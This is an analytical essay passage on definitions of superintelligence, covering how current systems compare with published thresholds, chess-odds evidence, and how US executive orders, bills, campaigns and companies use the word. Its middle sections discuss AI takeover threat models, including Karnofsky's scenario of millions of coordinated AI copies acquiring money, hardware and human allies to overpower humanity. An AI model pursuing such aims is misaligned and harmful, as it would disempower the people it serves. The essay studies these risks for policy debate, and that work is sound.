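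The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands superiority at literally everything, but it matters which exceptions remain. People's poor hearing has never stopped them from inventing things, including instruments more sensitive than any rabbit's ears. AI's known gaps are in choosing problems, judging results and inventing methods, which are a large part of turning knowledge into a new device. Until AI can do these things itself, the speed of the whole process depends on the people who do them.

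### Present systems against the published thresholds

By December 2026, AI had become superhuman (djbinder's word) at solving open mathematical problems. This is level 5 for a narrow task on the scale of Morris and colleagues, the same level as the best chess programs, although solving open mathematical problems is a far broader and more important task than chess. The best systems were also at least as good at physics calculations as specialists in every area tested, a breadth no single physicist could match.

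The best systems were hard to class as superintelligent on that scale, given their results on the Epoch test and in forecasting contests, where they roughly tied with good human forecasters. A determined advocate could still claim that they qualified, because the scale requires level 5 on "most" cognitive tasks without defining "most". The systems did not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires exceeding human performance by a large margin in virtually all domains. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, further progress in mathematics alone would not bring the systems much closer to Bostrom's threshold.

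Google DeepMind's threshold, beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have ten years for each problem, is even further off. Even in mathematics, nobody can say whether AI had reached it by December 2026. Mathematicians failed to settle the Jacobian conjecture in 87 years, but only a small number worked on it at once, and a coordinated team of 20,000 might have found the counterexample. The model that OpenAI tested in the autumn also failed to solve about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems it was given, though such a team might have solved even fewer.

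These judgments cover only systems that outsiders could observe. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from internal models, so the most capable systems may have been closer to the thresholds than public tests suggest.

How strongly the record counts against the technology reading depends on how likely someone thinks it is that present systems are superintelligent. Suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance that a true superintelligence would produce extraordinary machines within months, and a 20% chance that present systems qualify and have had those months. If the technology reading is right, there was still an 80% chance of seeing no such machines. If it is wrong, seeing none was almost certain. By Bayes's rule, the 10% falls only to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.9), or about 8%. Smith is certain that superintelligence is here, so his probability should fall to zero.

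Nobody can therefore consistently say both that superintelligence has arrived and that it delivers new technology immediately. Slower forecasts, such as Amodei's 5 to 10 years for biology or Narayanan and Kapoor's decades for the economy, are consistent with how little had changed by December 2026, less than five months after the Jacobian result. The first drugs and materials designed with the models of 2026 will be much better evidence, because they will show how many rounds of testing the designs needed.

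### Transforming production without far greater intelligence

Smith expects the world to change. He sees three ways machines could transform production even if they never become much smarter than the smartest people.

One is the number of minds available. The supply of human minds depends on births, which are falling in most countries, while anyone with enough money can build another data centre and run more copies of a model. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in the middle of any city. Robots, helped by cheap batteries, would extend this supply to physical work, and a data centre the size of a football field could do the thinking for a robot the size of an ant. Each person would direct a large amount of machinery, as in earlier industrial revolutions. This would require factories to build the robots, but not an AI that is smarter than its owner.

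Another is that AI might put Smith's "cloud laws" to practical use. If plasma follows them, for example, an AI might learn to control it in a fusion reactor without anyone writing down a theory. This would allow progress in sciences where people have made little. It is also the most speculative of the three, since nobody knows whether plasma has such patterns or is just chaotic.

The last concerns know-how that no one has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody fully knows how Zeiss does it, not even its employees. They rely on a vast number of small tricks, spread across many people who don't always notice that they are using them. He thinks this is why no competitor has managed to steal the skill. Refining rare-earth metals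 is similar, and Chinese companies have spent four decades accumulating their tricks.

Smith suggests that a company trying to catch up could put cameras and sensors on its workers and machines, and have an AI look for small improvements to try. Many would fail, but the factory would keep the ones that worked and start another round at once. He asks readers to imagine every company improving its processes five times faster than today. The gain would come from handling huge amounts of data quickly, and it would require a factory to run the trials.

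The Zeiss example also counts against one-shot design. An AI that had read every published paper on optics would still not know how to make those mirrors, because the necessary knowledge lies in the practical skills and habits of workers at a German factory.

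## Whether the danger depends on advanced technology

Many warnings about superintelligence feature extraordinary inventions, such as nanomachines that spread around the world, but most of the warnings don't depend on them. They require AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and whose advantage is large enough for them to win. Those conditions could be met even if the inventions would take decades or never work. Whether AI systems would have such goals is a separate dispute, so writers who discuss the outcome of a conflict usually assume that one occurs.

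### Human-level systems in great numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes blog post by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI could be dangerous without superhuman abilities or advanced weapons, because systems no smarter than people could win by outnumbering them. Karnofsky contrasts this with what he calls the "standard" argument, in which Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers" such as superhuman persuasion, strategy and hacking. These powers include the ability to develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but can defeat armies.

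He assumed an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Drawing on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that training it would take 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same computers to run copies of it:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

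That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1 and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less computing power, so there might soon be billions of them. Karnofsky compared them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

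The starting number of copies depends on an AI needing vastly more computing to train than to run. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, there would be only 3 million at first, roughly as many as serve in the American armed forces. The argument would then depend almost entirely on how quickly the population could grow.

Karnofsky also answered some common objections. He argued that AIs without bodies could work through human allies and remote-controlled machines. He thought people would probably see warning signs but might still fail to act on them, as often happens before revolutions. He also replied that rival companies' AIs would not keep one another in check if they cooperated against people. This last reply is the weakest, because it repeats his opening assumption that the AIs would coordinate. If half of them sided with people, the attackers would no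 longer have the advantage of numbers. Karnofsky says that he is assuming the conflict and leaving its causes for later.

Karnofsky's argument still involves technology, since the AIs in his sketch develop weapons and use robots to build military equipment. But human engineers could do these things too, given enough people, money and time, so the sketch doesn't require inventions that are beyond human ability or that appear overnight. Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him about the same idea in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, whose full title adds "even if they're no smarter than humans".

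### Small advantages

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to surpass people enormously, but they don't think it would have to do so to gain a decisive advantage. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that being strongly superior "on one or two dimensions" may be enough. They note that groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have repeatedly dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, even though their brains were much the same.

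Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico supports part of this argument. He landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He didn't have to invent anything to win. But he also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of the people defending the city. His steel, ships and horses came from centuries of work by other people. So the conquest shows that a small force can defeat a much larger one when it has better equipment and finds allies. It is little evidence of how a newly built AI would get better equipment, or of how much advantage intelligence alone provides.

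Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, in which an AI quickly develops nanotechnology, is only one way an AI might win. His conclusion rests on more general premises about what AI systems would want, whether they could act in the world, and whether people could stop them. Showing that nanomachines are impractical would rule out one route. If an AI had ten independent routes to victory, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Without the nanotechnology route, it would be about 87%.

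This calculation holds only if the routes are independent. If most of them required an untested device to work the first time, or factories to be built within weeks, the same obstacle could block them all. Defenders of the argument often decline to list the routes, arguing that nobody can predict what a much more capable opponent will do. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity to a chess amateur facing a grandmaster. The amateur can't say how the game will go, but can be confident of losing.

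### Gods and gorillas

Some critics think that people find such arguments convincing partly because they are imagining a godlike machine. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) described experiencing this himself. In the "god scenario", an intelligence explosion suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. Wulfsohn would have put its probability at much less than 50%, but he wrote that it "dominated my thinking". Other possibilities, such as slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence or people keeping control of what they had built, felt much less real to him.

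He attributed the scenario's appeal partly to his love of science fiction, the high value he placed on intelligence, and vivid writing, including Urban's blog post. He overcame that appeal largely by researching other scenarios in detail. In the much less dramatic scenario that came to worry him most, several world powers get advanced AI at about the same time and keep it under control, and existing institutions survive with all their problems.

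Readers replied that a catastrophe might happen long before a godlike machine existed, for example if robot weapons undermined nuclear deterrence or countries went to war over an AI race. One wrote that most people working on the risk of extinction from AI did not believe the extreme version, and that most of the credible alternatives were also very dangerous. Wulfsohn himself still considered the god scenario a real possibility. His essay describes only his own thinking, and a vivid scenario can still be accurate. But the essay suggests a useful test, which is whether the danger still seems serious without a godlike machine. Karnofsky's argument passes this test, at least for readers who accept his assumption that the AIs would coordinate.

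*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) criticises a common way of explaining superintelligence, which compares people to gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Brock traces the comparison to a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that machines more intelligent than people could be "very powerful relative to us". He objects that it shows helplessness without establishing which abilities would make people equally helpless. He says anyone who uses it has to identify what the machine can do and explain how that becomes "power over people who may oppose it". The version that annoys him moves from being better at a task to being smarter in general to choosing the future.

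The history of gorillas supports his complaint. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla however clever the person was, and for most of human history people were little threat to gorillas as a species. People became a threat once there were many of them, with guns, farms and roads. Intelligence made all of that possible, but it took thousands of generations, and the power came from numbers and tools as well as brains. People also build AI systems and run the power stations that keep them going, whereas gorillas didn't design people or supply their food.

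The comparison is therefore weak evidence by itself, but more careful writers give further arguments. Karnofsky supplies steps that Brock asks for, since the AIs he describes gain power through numbers, money and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares devote a chapter of their book to how intelligence becomes power. Brock is right that a system can choose actions that lead to an outcome without feeling anything about it, but such a system can still do harm, just as a chess program can win without wanting to in any human sense. Brock accepts that software connected to important systems can do real damage.

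### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is one way to measure how far skill can make up for fewer resources. Nobody can invent a new piece during a game, so players can gain an advantage only by playing better. A much stronger player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some of their own pieces.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used odds to test Miles's analogy. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, while a master is rated about 2200, the best people about 2850 and the chess program Stockfish about 3550. In an equal game, titotal's chance of beating Stockfish would be roughly one in a million. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, titotal won about half the time, and with a rook missing, about one game in fifty. titotal concluded that some gap in resources is always too large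 for intelligence to overcome, and that humanity might have such an advantage over an AI that it caught early.

In the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Stockfish assumes its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it is a queen down, it doesn't try tricks that would fool a person but not a computer. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against people. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated until the person makes a mistake.

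Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes how much difference training for odds made. In March 2024 a general-purpose version playing without a knight lost heavily to the grandmaster David Navara. That December a version trained for odds beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reported later results in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). He reported others in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) and in two posts on the project's site, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026). A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

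| Date | Leela's handicap | Time each person had | Opponent | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A knight | Various, all fast | David Navara | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | A knight | Various, all fast | Awonder Liang | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 8.5–0.5 |
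| Mid-2025 | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | A queen, in return for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only person to beat Leela overall at that speed in the March 2026 challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. Winning is also hard in slow games. In Jerusalem, even with an extra rook, players beat Leela only when a computer analysis rated their play at least 97% accurate.

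These results contradict a confident earlier prediction. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that losing a queen would lower the chess program AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. By December 2025, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person needed to be nearly an international master (a rating of about 2400) to break even in blitz games against Leela without its queen. The prediction may still be right for slow games, but it was wrong by hundreds of points for fast ones.

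How much time people have makes an enormous difference. The rating system assumes that a player with a lead of d points will score, on average:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Jerusalem Leela scored 71%, which corresponds to a rating of 2321, about 155 points above its opponents. In blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, also without a rook, it scored 75%, for a rating of 2909. Over a 60-move game, people had about two hours in Jerusalem and five minutes in blitz, while Leela played quickly in both. Having 24 times as long to think therefore gave people an advantage of nearly 600 points, enough to turn an even match into one where they would score about 97%. The comparison is rough, because the opponents were different and many of the Jerusalem players were improving teenagers whose ratings were probably too low.

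Leela still loses if its handicap is big enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life describes beating it, after several attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. titotal was therefore right that a limit exists, but Stockfish was a misleading guide to where it is.

The chess analogy is limited because the real world differs from chess in ways that help both sides. The smarter side would benefit from having more options than any board game allows, such as making alliances, acquiring resources before a conflict began, or developing new technology. It would also gain more from speed, since in chess even the fastest thinker has to wait for the opponent to move.

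Other differences favour people. An AI might start with a far greater disadvantage than a missing queen, especially if it still relied on people for electricity and computers while the world's armies opposed it. Luck is also more likely to decide a single conflict than a long series of games. Leela has had plenty of practice, too. Kolby Mcgowan, who produces training games for it, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the developers now use more than 400,000 games against a program that imitates human play. An AI could practise for a real conflict only in simulations, which would be much less accurate than a simulated chess game.

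### How much depends on the system

A single copy of a human-level AI would be in about the same position as one clever employee, and hardly a threat to everyone else. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be much more formidable than "human-level" suggests. Google DeepMind's minimum for superintelligence works out to the thinking of about 200,000 full-time experts, and Karnofsky's AIs would do 1,500 times as much work. If they coordinated well, they might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. So his argument doesn't require a mind cleverer than any person's, but it may still require superintelligence. The question doesn't arise for "overwhelming superintelligence", because its definition already includes the assumption that people could not compete.

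The technology reading matters most to the scenario in which a single new system defeats an alert world within days. Such a system would start with almost nothing, so it would need either an invention that multiplied its resources very quickly or control of powerful existing machinery. If rapid nanotechnology is doubtful, this scenario is much less likely.

The same doubts matter much less if people gradually hand over more of the economy to AI. By the time a conflict began, AI systems might already be running factories, robots and weapons. Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* suggests that AI could come to dominate over many decades or even centuries, and that the consequences could be as great as those of a sudden takeover. For instance, one set of values might become permanently entrenched.

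If an AI has to wait for factories and experiments, people have more time to notice a problem and respond. The chess results suggest that extra thinking time can help a great deal. But chess players know they are in a game and use their time to look for the best move, while governments and companies might spend the extra years arguing about whether there was a problem at all.

### Hopes of benefit

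The expected benefits of superintelligence also depend on it producing advanced technology, often more than the dangers do. A system only has to be better than its opponents to defeat them, but a cancer treatment has to work, however poor the alternatives are. The chess engine Leela wins with fewer pieces because its human opponents make mistakes, and treating a tumour can't rely on mistakes like these. A medicine also has to pass trials and reach patients, whereas a weapon can matter without being widely adopted.

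*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that an AI working on fusion power, another hoped-for benefit, would still need experiments to improve its designs, though it might run them more efficiently than people do. If asked to make more paperclips, the AI would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories near their suppliers, much as a management consultant would.

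Some benefits would need no new inventions. Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could give nearly everyone a good tutor, lawyer or accountant at low cost, mainly because there would be so many of them. Karnofsky argues that AIs in such numbers could also pose a danger without being smarter than people. Other benefits would take more than numbers. Someone would still have to build houses, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease would need new knowledge about the brain as well as more minds.

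Anyone weighing a proposed ban on superintelligence against the cures it might delay should assume the same pace of technological progress for the dangers and the cures. A company that promises to cure most diseases within ten years can't dismiss the danger by arguing that new technology takes too long to develop. A sceptic who thinks extraordinary inventions are generations away should expect neither nanomachines nor most of the hoped-for cures soon, and would still have to answer Karnofsky's argument that AI could be dangerous without such inventions.

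## How governments, campaigns and companies use the word

Anyone who wants to ban, regulate or build superintelligence has to decide what the word covers. By December 2026, public definitions ranged from one that includes spam filters to one that includes only machines able to destroy humanity.

### The American executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI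 standards, has already started using the new term.

The order defines SI by borrowing the definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, so a system doesn't have to be clever to count. The definition covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of goals that people set. Under the statute, these systems take in information about their surroundings, automatically build models from it and use the models to come up with options.

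The order's stated reason for the change is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump gave another reason at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he also held a poll on Truth Social, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

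These reasons don't fit the definition. The order praises "today's frontier systems", meaning the most capable ones, but applies the new name to everything the statute calls AI, however weak or old.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper legal definition of SI and to consider whether it should replace the statute's definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November. By early December no public record of a proposal existed, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

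California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with his own order that state agencies keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever name the federal government adopts. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted on 1 December that from next year Congress would not use the new term either, except for a large language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or is close to it. Lieu's usage is much nearer to Bostrom's than the federal order's is, although "close to" would include some systems that fall short.

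Federal agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms in use. A State Department web page calls a supply-chain agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The researchers may have named their projects before the order. The Pentagon also has to make the change, and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

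The renaming does not by itself change which technologies federal law covers, as Wiley Rein points out, but it makes political arguments harder to follow. On 22 September Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to keep America ahead of China. The next day two members of Congress unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Trump was using the word for AI in general, while the bill's sponsors meant machines that outperform people.

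### Bills, a petition and a draft treaty

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, sponsored the ban. Their definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By the time they unveiled the bill, the AI had to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The early wording would have banned AGI, and arguably systems already on sale in 2026, which matched human experts in mathematics, physics and much else. The later wording excludes AI that only matches humans, and "most" is a higher requirement than "a broad range".

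The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks. This part of the definition resembles "overwhelming superintelligence" because it depends on both the machine's abilities and how well people can defend themselves.

Sanders and Casar would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new federal department had set rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The weapons criterion is the closest any of the bills comes to naming a technology, but it applies to any system able to help with the design,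 whether or not anyone builds the weapon.

Sanders called for the ban again in a Senate speech on 2 December, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January, with a Senate majority behind him.

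Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an earlier, milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, developers who deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, and the department would study responses, including nationalisation, to the most extreme cases.

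Hawley and Blumenthal define artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also counts. Because the second condition only requires matching people, an AGI that met the other two would qualify without being better than a person at anything.

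The best-known campaign document, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, sets a higher threshold. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published it in October 2025. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories want development prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Sanders's staff quoted that demand in a draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The statement's definition is close to Bostrom's, but "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

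The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, has drafted an international treaty that defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive abilities are so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition directly describes what MIRI fears, but inspectors could hardly test for it, because the only conclusive proof that an AI met it would be the destruction of humanity. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

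Both bills and the treaty rely on counting computer operations, because officials can check a planned training run before the system exists. The treaty would prohibit training with more than 10^24 operations. The line for advanced AI is 10^25 in Sanders and Casar's bill and 10^26 in Hawley and Blumenthal's. If 10,000 H100 chips each did 10^15 operations a second without interruption, they would reach the three lines in about 28 hours, 12 days and 116 days.

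These counts are easier to enforce than definitions of ability, but they measure computing rather than ability. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is about twice the threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause, and GPT-4 was clearly not superintelligent. If better methods let developers match the ability of a system just over the threshold with a tenth of the computing, the new system would fall well below it. So it makes sense that the sponsors use the count to decide which systems to pause or inspect, but describe superintelligence by what it can do.

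### What companies promise

OpenAI gave its clearest definition in *Governance of Superintelligence*, a May 2023 post that describes superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". That definition depends on what OpenAI means by AGI, which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more demanding than the usual definition of AGI as roughly equal to a typical person, so Sanders and Casar's bill might ban as superintelligence a machine that OpenAI called AGI.

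Altman later linked the word more closely to invention. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", and that superintelligent tools could greatly speed up scientific discovery. Like Bostrom, he presented the discoveries as a result of having such tools.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter from July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described superintelligence as a personal assistant for everyone, which would help people pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. He expected people to use it largely through devices such as glasses that see what the wearer sees. He didn't specify in the letter how capable the assistant must be, but on a call with investors the same day he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

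Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in yet another way in late 2026. He wrote, in a passage Giella quotes, that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The figure shouldn't be taken literally, since Brock's objection that intelligence is not a quantity applies to it. But Wang plainly meant something that could take over society, rather than the device worn on the face that Zuckerberg's letter was about.

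Microsoft uses the phrase "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, introduced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He wanted very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to be "domain specific", with medicine and clean energy as examples. His usage drops the breadth that every definition from Good to Google DeepMind requires. That may be deliberate, since Suleyman argued that narrower systems would be easier to control.

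Microsoft had already written about a "path to medical superintelligence" in June 2025, when one of its systems correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for experienced doctors. But the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, which made them an unusually weak comparison. Even in a fair comparison, the system would have been superhuman only at diagnosis, as Stockfish is only at chess.

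Companies have commercial reasons to use an impressive word loosely, and reasons to please the government. According to Stanciuc, six technology executives signed the copy of the executive order that Trump posted online. They included Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose companies had both described superintelligence as something far beyond ordinary AI.

### The definitions side by side

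| Source | Tasks covered | Comparison class | Margin | Technology mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any prediction, recommendation or decision for a goal people set | None | None | None in the definition |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Most domains, plus long autonomous work and possible self-modification | Humans, not specified further | A tie is enough | None |
| Sanders and Casar | Most domains, or whatever disempowering humanity takes | Humans, or humanity as a whole | Any | Weapons, as a warning sign |
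| Future of Life Institute | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | "Significantly" better | None |
| MIRI | Whatever destroying humanity takes | Humanity as a whole | Enough to succeed | None |
| OpenAI | Not specified | AGI | "Dramatically" more capable | None in the definition |
| Meta | Everything, according to Zuckerberg | Human intelligence | Any for Zuckerberg, "1000x" for Wang | Glasses, as a way to use it |
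| Microsoft | Often a single field | Not specified | Not specified | Medicine and clean energy, as goals |

None of the sources requires a system to have invented anything to count as superintelligent. They present the technologies in the last column as warning signs, accompaniments or hopes. The sources mainly differ on how broad the system's abilities must be, who or what it must outperform, and by how much. The executive order, OpenAI and Microsoft each leave at least one of these unspecified. Google DeepMind's researchers were more precise than any of these sources, but they were writing for other researchers and didn't need to win votes or customers.

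### Three test cases

Three imaginary systems show how much the differences matter. The first is a spam filter that learns from messages people have marked as junk. The second outperforms the best experts at research in every branch of science and engineering but has built nothing. The third can only design molecular machines, and one of its designs has become a working molecular assembler. The table also includes a hypothetical rule, based on the technology reading, that would apply to any system that had produced a device from a list of extraordinary inventions.

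| Source of the definition | Spam filter | Research system | Assembler designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | No | Possibly | No |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Possibly | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Only if it is as good at other cognitive tasks | No |
| MIRI | No | Only if it could destroy humanity | No |
| OpenAI | No | Possibly | No |
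| Meta | No | Only if it is better at everything else too | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Probably |
| Rule based on inventions | No | No | Yes |

The spam filter meets every part of the statute's definition. People give it the goal of keeping junk out of their inboxes, it builds a model from old messages, it predicts whether a new one is junk, and its decision changes what appears on their screens. A filter that only followed a list of banned words might not qualify, because it wouldn't build a model.

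The research system is hard to classify under several definitions because research is only part of what people do with their minds. Under the two bills, its classification depends on how officials count domains. It might lead in every field on a list of 40 academic subjects, but on a list of 40 occupations it might lead only in the few that consist mainly of research. A law that relied on "most domains" would need an official list, or the courts would have to decide one system at a time. If the system were also far better than everyone at persuading, managing and everything else, nearly every definition in the table would cover it, and none would require it to build anything first. MIRI's would still depend on how well humanity could defend itself.

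The assembler designer would fail most of the tests because it can't do anything else, even though the device it designed would be more extraordinary than any machine in history. It might, however, have one of Sanders and Casar's precursor characteristics if its designs helped people make weapons. AlphaFold is also superhuman at one task but can't do unrelated ones, such as planning a holiday.

### What a rule would catch, and when

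The executive order's usage is harmless as a label but far too broad for a ban. Banning everything it calls Super Intelligence would outlaw spam filters, credit-card fraud checks and film recommendation software. Even requiring every system to be reported would make the important cases hard to find. If one system in 100,000 were dangerous and inspectors examined 100 a day in random order, they would find a dangerous one on average about every 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years.

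A broad definition of AI is useful in other laws. For example, a law against discrimination should cover a simple program that sorts job applications, because the program can discriminate, but lawmakers would have no reason to call it superintelligent.

A rule based on inventions, by contrast, could apply too late. If a company finished the research system in January 2027 and needed four years of experiments and construction to produce an assembler, the rule would first apply in 2031. In the meantime, the company could run millions of copies, let them improve their successors and connect them to important systems. Thieves or foreign spies could also steal the program. If an assembler turned out to be impossible, the rule would never apply. The rule would also miss the danger Karnofsky describes, which comes from the large number of copies running.

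One advantage of such a rule is that its trigger would be easy to recognise. Experts can argue for years about whether a system exceeds people in most domains, but it would be clear whether an assembler works. Developers could make a system look weaker than it is on a test, but they could also evade this rule by hiding an assembler or not building the devices on the list.

Regulating assemblers directly would be a simpler way to address worries about them. Governments already control enriched uranium this way, regardless of how intelligent its makers are. A law on assemblers would apply whether the designer was the specialised program, a superintelligence or a team of human chemists. A law on superintelligence could then apply to the research system while it had still produced only research results.
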